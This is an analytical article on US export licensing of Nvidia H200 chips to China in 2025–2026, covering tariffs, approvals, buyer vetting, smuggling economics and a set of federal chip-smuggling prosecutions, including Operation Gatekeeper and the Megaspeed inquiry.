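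The tariff is easier to defend. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and the Constitution's export clause does not cover imports. But the chips enter the United States only because BIS requires them to, and chips that stay in American data centers are exempt, so a court might conclude that the tariff is in substance an export tax. It might also ask how imports that stay only long enough to be tested threaten national security. The chipmakers would be the natural plaintiffs, but they would be suing the government that decides their license applications.

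### Many approvals, few deliveries

BIS approved H200 sales to China quickly, but almost no chips shipped at first. BIS export enforcement chief David Peters told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, with a limit of 75,000 chips per license. None had received any, because Beijing had told them to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. In July, BIS head Kessler still described "minimal exports," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent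 take deliveries*.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

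At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips. That is consistent with AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. It is much harder to reconcile with the article's main claim, from two unnamed people, that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, since those would be worth about $18 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

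### Do legal sales reduce smuggling?

The argument that licensed sales reduce smuggling rests on the price premium smugglers can charge. Suppose an approved Chinese company can buy an H200 for $30,000 plus the full tariff, or $37,500. It has no reason to pay a smuggler more than that, so the premium over the $30,000 price cannot exceed $7,500. In the earlier example of 1,000 smuggled chips, the smuggler would then earn $7.5 million, spend $3 million on concealment and keep $4.5 million. Against an expected loss of $9 million, the shipment would lose money on average. A Hong Kong shell company that never pays fines would still ship, because it would risk only the $30 million of goods, an expected loss of $3 million at a 10% chance of detection.

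Licensed sales can replace smuggling only for buyers who can get a license and are content with an H200. A Blackwell chip has more than twice the H200's total processing performance (TPP), and a company that wants one still has to go to a smuggler. Licensed sales may also make smuggling safer. While the ban lasted, a newly delivered H200 in a Chinese data center was strong evidence of a violation. Now the owner may have a license, or a copy of somebody else's, and an investigator has to match the chip to the paperwork. The January rule does not require exporters to report serial numbers, though BIS can make this a condition of individual licenses.

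If the first argument is right, the unofficial price of an H200 in China should fall towards the legal price as deliveries grow, and H200s should become rare in new smuggling cases. If the second is right, Blackwell prices should not fall, and investigators should start to find licensed H200s at companies that BIS never approved. Both could happen together, with smugglers moving to better chips. The popularity of the B200 in mid-2025 suggests that many smugglers had already done so.

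Price changes so far count against the first argument. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one person quoted by AsiaOne. The increase alone is around $70,000 a chip, several times the premiums that Epoch AI found in earlier deals. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan.

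But this is a poor test, because most of the legal chips had not arrived. Demand for computing power was also surging, and Beijing's import limits affect the premium in the same way as an American ban. Small quantities of H200s were reportedly reaching the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. The episode does show that an American license lowers the premium only if China lets the chips in.

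### Vetting the buyers

Under the ban, BIS had to keep H200s out of China. The January rule instead requires it to decide which Chinese companies may have them and then check what those companies do with them. If an approved buyer resells its chips to an unapproved company in China, that is a transfer within the country, for which BIS still presumes it will deny a license. BIS needs the cooperation of the Chinese government to detect such resales, because that government schedules BIS's end-use checks.

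BIS expected the rule to add about 100 license applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork for applicants at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. The extra paperwork covers US supply, foundry capacity, site security and a list of cloud customers. Kessler pressed staff to speed up the H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

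New Matrix, one of the companies that passed the review, received approval to assemble H200s into servers. When New York Times reporters went to its listed address in a Beijing industrial park, they found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The property managers had no record of the 17-month-old company. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which carried the investigation, adds that New Matrix's owners have ties to a private equity fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts who studied the corporate records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with the fund. A visit before approval would have revealed the empty office, though an empty office does not prove diversion. The reporters found a second approved company with an empty office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared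 to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the license terms.

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's licensing records for these chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee also said that Nvidia had proposed to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales.

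The US approved the export of more than 879,000 AI chips to China from December 2025 through May 2026, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The figure counts approvals rather than sales, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped." Some of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as alleged Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which together make up 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

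Chris McGuire, a former US official, said that the share going to listed companies "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review." Commerce replied that it was following the January rule and its "significant additional national security-related requirements." That is correct, but while the rule excludes military end users, as the EAR defines them, and companies on the Entity List, it does not disqualify buyers for being on the Pentagon's list. Nvidia said that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes, and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. The conditions still apply to chips already delivered.

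## Smuggling investigations and prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Federal prosecutors began announcing AI-chip smuggling cases in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had announced at least six. The table follows the Justice Department's accounts, which are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

| Announced, defendants | Period | Chips and value | Transit | Rule allegedly broken | Last reported stage |
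|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 5, 2025: Geng, Yang | Oct. 2022–July 2025 | H100s and others, tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | License for China | Arrested |
| Nov. 20, 2025: Ho, Raymond, Li, Chen | Sept. 2023–Nov. 2025 | 400 A100s exported; H100s and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | License for China; smuggling | Arrested |
| Dec. 8, 2025: Hsu, Yuan, Gong | Nov. 2023–Nov. 2025 | H100s and H200s, at least $160m | Singapore, Malaysia | License for China; smuggling | Hsu guilty; trial of the others postponed |
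| March 19, 2026: Liaw, Chang, Sun | 2024–2025 | $2.5bn of servers bought, at least $510m diverted | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | License for China; smuggling | Sun guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang at large |
| March 25, 2026: Zheng, Kelly, English | From May 2023 | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | Thailand | License for China; smuggling | Charged |
| Oct. 1, 2026: Lui | – | Servers, over $300m | Malaysia, Singapore | License for China; smuggling | Arrested |

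Some defendants' cases may be further along than the last column shows. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence but does not identify the cases.

### From the rule to the first arrests

All six cases rest on the license requirement for China, which BIS introduced in October 2022. None appears to depend on the headquarters test, perhaps because a prosecutor who can show that chips went to China does not have to explain a chain of holding companies to a jury.

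The first announcement came more than two years and nine months after the chip rule took effect. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025), Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang founded their California company shortly after the license requirement began and exported illegally until July 2025. If the first case under the November 2026 remote-access rule takes as long, it will be announced around September 2029.

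Part of the delay comes from proving where the chips went. Geng and Yang's shipping papers named customers in Singapore and Malaysia, where the chips ordinarily needed no license. The Sun Malaysia reports that US export control officers in Singapore could not confirm that the goods on one $28.5 million invoice had arrived, and that the customer did not exist at the listed address. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China instead of the supposed customers. In the Florida case, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes more than $3.89 million in transfers from China to a front company. Bank records help establish a destination that the shipping papers hide, but agents have to obtain them and connect them to particular shipments.

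The methods of concealment were fairly ordinary: front companies, false customer certificates, misdescribed shipments and changed labels. Exporters sometimes detected them. In October 2023, one of the defendants in the Georgia case ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. The seller noticed that the emails included someone from a Chinese company but nobody from the Thai one. The chipmaker then tried and failed to verify the buyer, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. Neither that order nor one for 500 servers in April 2024 went through. Prosecutors filed charges almost two years later.

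A seller's checks are much weaker when its own executives take part in the smuggling. Prosecutors accuse Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, of using a Southeast Asian company to send servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they and a broker, Willy Sun, deceived the manufacturer's compliance staff with thousands of non-working replicas. Sun and another broker allegedly also prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, and an end-use check that only counted boxes would not have exposed the deception.

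The $2.5 billion in that case is the value of all the servers the Southeast Asian company bought. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The timing would fit a rush to ship before the Diffusion Rule's May 15 compliance date. The $510 million from this one alleged scheme is about half of the $1 billion in smuggled chips that the Financial Times found for the three months after the H20 restriction, so the true total for those months may well have been higher.

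Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. He must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and the court has scheduled his sentencing for September 2027. Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia. Taiwan has begun its own case, in which prosecutors in Keelung allege that 74 of 130 servers with newer B300 chips reached China.

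### Operation Gatekeeper

The Houston case provides the fullest public account of how BIS investigates chip smuggling. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips. Court documents seen by CyberScoop put the number at more than 7,000 chips, or about $23,000 each. Hsu received more than $50 million from China to help pay for them. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called this the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT (2025), a South Texas public broadcaster.

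The charges against Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong mainly concern other goods, worth about $30 million, that agents found in New Jersey. A Hong Kong logistics company connects the two sets of shipments. It was the customer for at least some of the New Jersey goods and had paid at least $1.5 million to a Houston company that, judging by the dates and the chips, must be Hsu's.

BIS's Dallas office investigated with the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. BIS had already seized a misdescribed shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, agents learned on May 10 that pallets in a New Jersey warehouse were bound for China, and two days later a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent watched workers there cover Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Agents then removed the goods.

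The buyers thought the undercover agent had stolen the chips. They offered $1 million to get them back if their own inspectors could check them first. Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly supplied the inspectors and agreed to tell them not to mention China. On May 27, undercover agents watched six people open and count the boxes, and $1 million then arrived in a bank account the government had set up. Trucks came to collect the goods the next morning, and BIS detained everything. The goods included 91 boards designed to hold eight H200s each, or 728 chips if all were full.

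Yuan allegedly then helped prepare a false story about the customer, hoping BIS would release the goods. He faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act. Gong, who owns a New York technology company, allegedly directed the relabelling. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), sworn by another Commerce Department agent, charges conspiracy and smuggling. Both men pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

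To stop this one group of shipments, agents searched export records, interviewed warehouse staff, visited an empty business address and ran an undercover operation for more than two weeks. BIS had too few agents to do this for many shipments at once.

### The H200 decision in court

Ganjei announced the case on December 8, 2025, saying, "The country that controls these chips will control AI technology." Trump announced the H200 decision hours later. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported the two announcements together.

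Trump's decision did not make the earlier exports legal. The crime is exporting a controlled chip without the required license, and Fox states that neither Yuan, the companies involved nor their known co-conspirators had a license or had applied for one. BIS's January 2026 rule kept the license requirement, so the same shipments would still be illegal today. The Supreme Court rejected a stronger version of this defense in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), allowing a prosecution for earlier arms sales to proceed even though the president had completely lifted the embargo before the indictment.

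The policy change can still complicate a trial. To convict under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors must prove that a defendant acted willfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. An announcement in December could not have affected what Yuan believed in May, and neither could private White House discussions that month, unless he knew about them. But jurors who hear that the president has approved the same chip for the same country may wonder whether the government was ever serious about the ban. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) quotes Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, as saying the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls." Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases, suggested calling a Commerce licensing officer to testify that Trump's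 comments had not changed the policy in force at the time.

Prosecutors also have to decide how much to say about national security. If they stress the danger of H200s in China, the defense can point to the licenses. Without that argument, the case is about missing permits and false labels, which should be enough for a conviction but gives a judge less reason to impose a long sentence.

Lawyers for one of the defendants asked for records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China, arguing that the records might help prove their client innocent. In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the Justice Department to disclose nonpublic White House material. He reasoned that the president and the department together form the branch of government that prosecutes, so prosecutors had to look for any presidential policy affecting enforcement, published or not. The department claimed privilege and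 asked him to reconsider. Hoyt had earlier indicated that failing to produce the records would justify dismissing the case.

On June 15, the day the trial was due to start, the judge withdrew his demand for White House records and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). He had decided that prosecutors had met their obligations without the records. Cannon thought the underlying argument could return in other cases, because Trump directs the Justice Department so openly.

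That is the latest reported ruling in the case, and no trial date has been reported. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. The court had scheduled his sentencing for February 18, 2026, but it is unclear from public reports whether it took place.

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, raises the separate question of whether a large supplier can influence an inquiry into its own customer.

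EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation from a public statement by the Justice and Commerce departments. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

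The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees have asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia contacted investigators, and whether anyone halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. They set a deadline of December 1, 2026. The Justice Department did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing in its statement.

Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry and site visits had given it no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. Megaspeed has said it complies with US export rules. Nvidia's decision to stop sales in June does not contradict its statement, since a supplier may drop a customer under investigation without thinking it guilty.

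The transfer proves little by itself, because BIS eventually has to hand a criminal case to the Justice Department. The records would be more revealing if they showed that Nvidia had complained shortly before the transfer, or that superiors had stopped BIS agents who wanted to keep working.

### Did enforcement rise as licensing relaxed?

Officials promised more enforcement. In May 2025, a senior BIS official said the bureau would seek larger penalties from exporters that ignored red flags. When prosecutors announced the arrest of Greg Lui in October 2026, BIS enforcement chief David Peters said the bureau would use "all lawful means" to hold violators accountable, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The next month, Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centers abroad, but gave no details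 and said he had not briefed his officials. Kessler's request to more than double the enforcement budget for 2027 is better evidence of priorities than these statements, though Congress has to provide the money.

The number of cases also rose. BIS's published accomplishments for fiscal 2022 to 2024 include none, while the Justice Department later announced six in 14 months. Three of the six came after Trump's H200 decision, including the two with the largest alleged diversions. Prosecutors in the Lui case allege more than $300 million in shipments. The shipments went through Malaysia and Singapore, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026).

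Commerce opened the Megaspeed inquiry in 2024, and agents were already working on Gatekeeper in February 2025. Investigators would probably have brought several of these cases whatever Trump decided about the H200, so the rise in cases does not show that officials tightened enforcement to balance looser licensing.

The six cases also cover only roughly 6% of the estimated trade by value. Their shipments total a little over $1 billion, including some that never reached China. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, which would be worth about $16.5 billion at $25,000 each.

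Penalties are the weakest evidence of a crackdown. In Operation Gatekeeper, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash, and Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have pleaded guilty. But no large civil penalty over smuggled AI chips is publicly known. By comparison, the software company Cadence agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university. For most defendants in the table, the known consequences so far are arrest, legal costs and the loss of any goods the government seized.

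Defenders of the administration can reasonably argue that strict prosecution supports paid licensing, because buyers have little reason to undergo a review, accept conditions and pay a 25% tariff if smugglers go unpunished. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, similarly told CyberScoop that a black market "undermines any attempt at strategic control" because the chips go to unknown users.

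That argument depends on the government knowing more about licensed buyers than about smugglers' customers. BIS has approved companies with empty offices, which weakens the argument considerably. If BIS does not know who is behind an approved company, a licensed H200 may reach the same kind of user as a smuggled one, with the main difference being that the government collects its 25% on the licensed chip.

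Prosecutors have acted as if the two policies were compatible. They brought new cases involving H200s after the president had approved their sale, and when Hoyt ordered disclosure, they fought the order instead of dropping the charges. Judges have not yet shown whether they will punish smuggling a chip as severely once the government licenses its sale.
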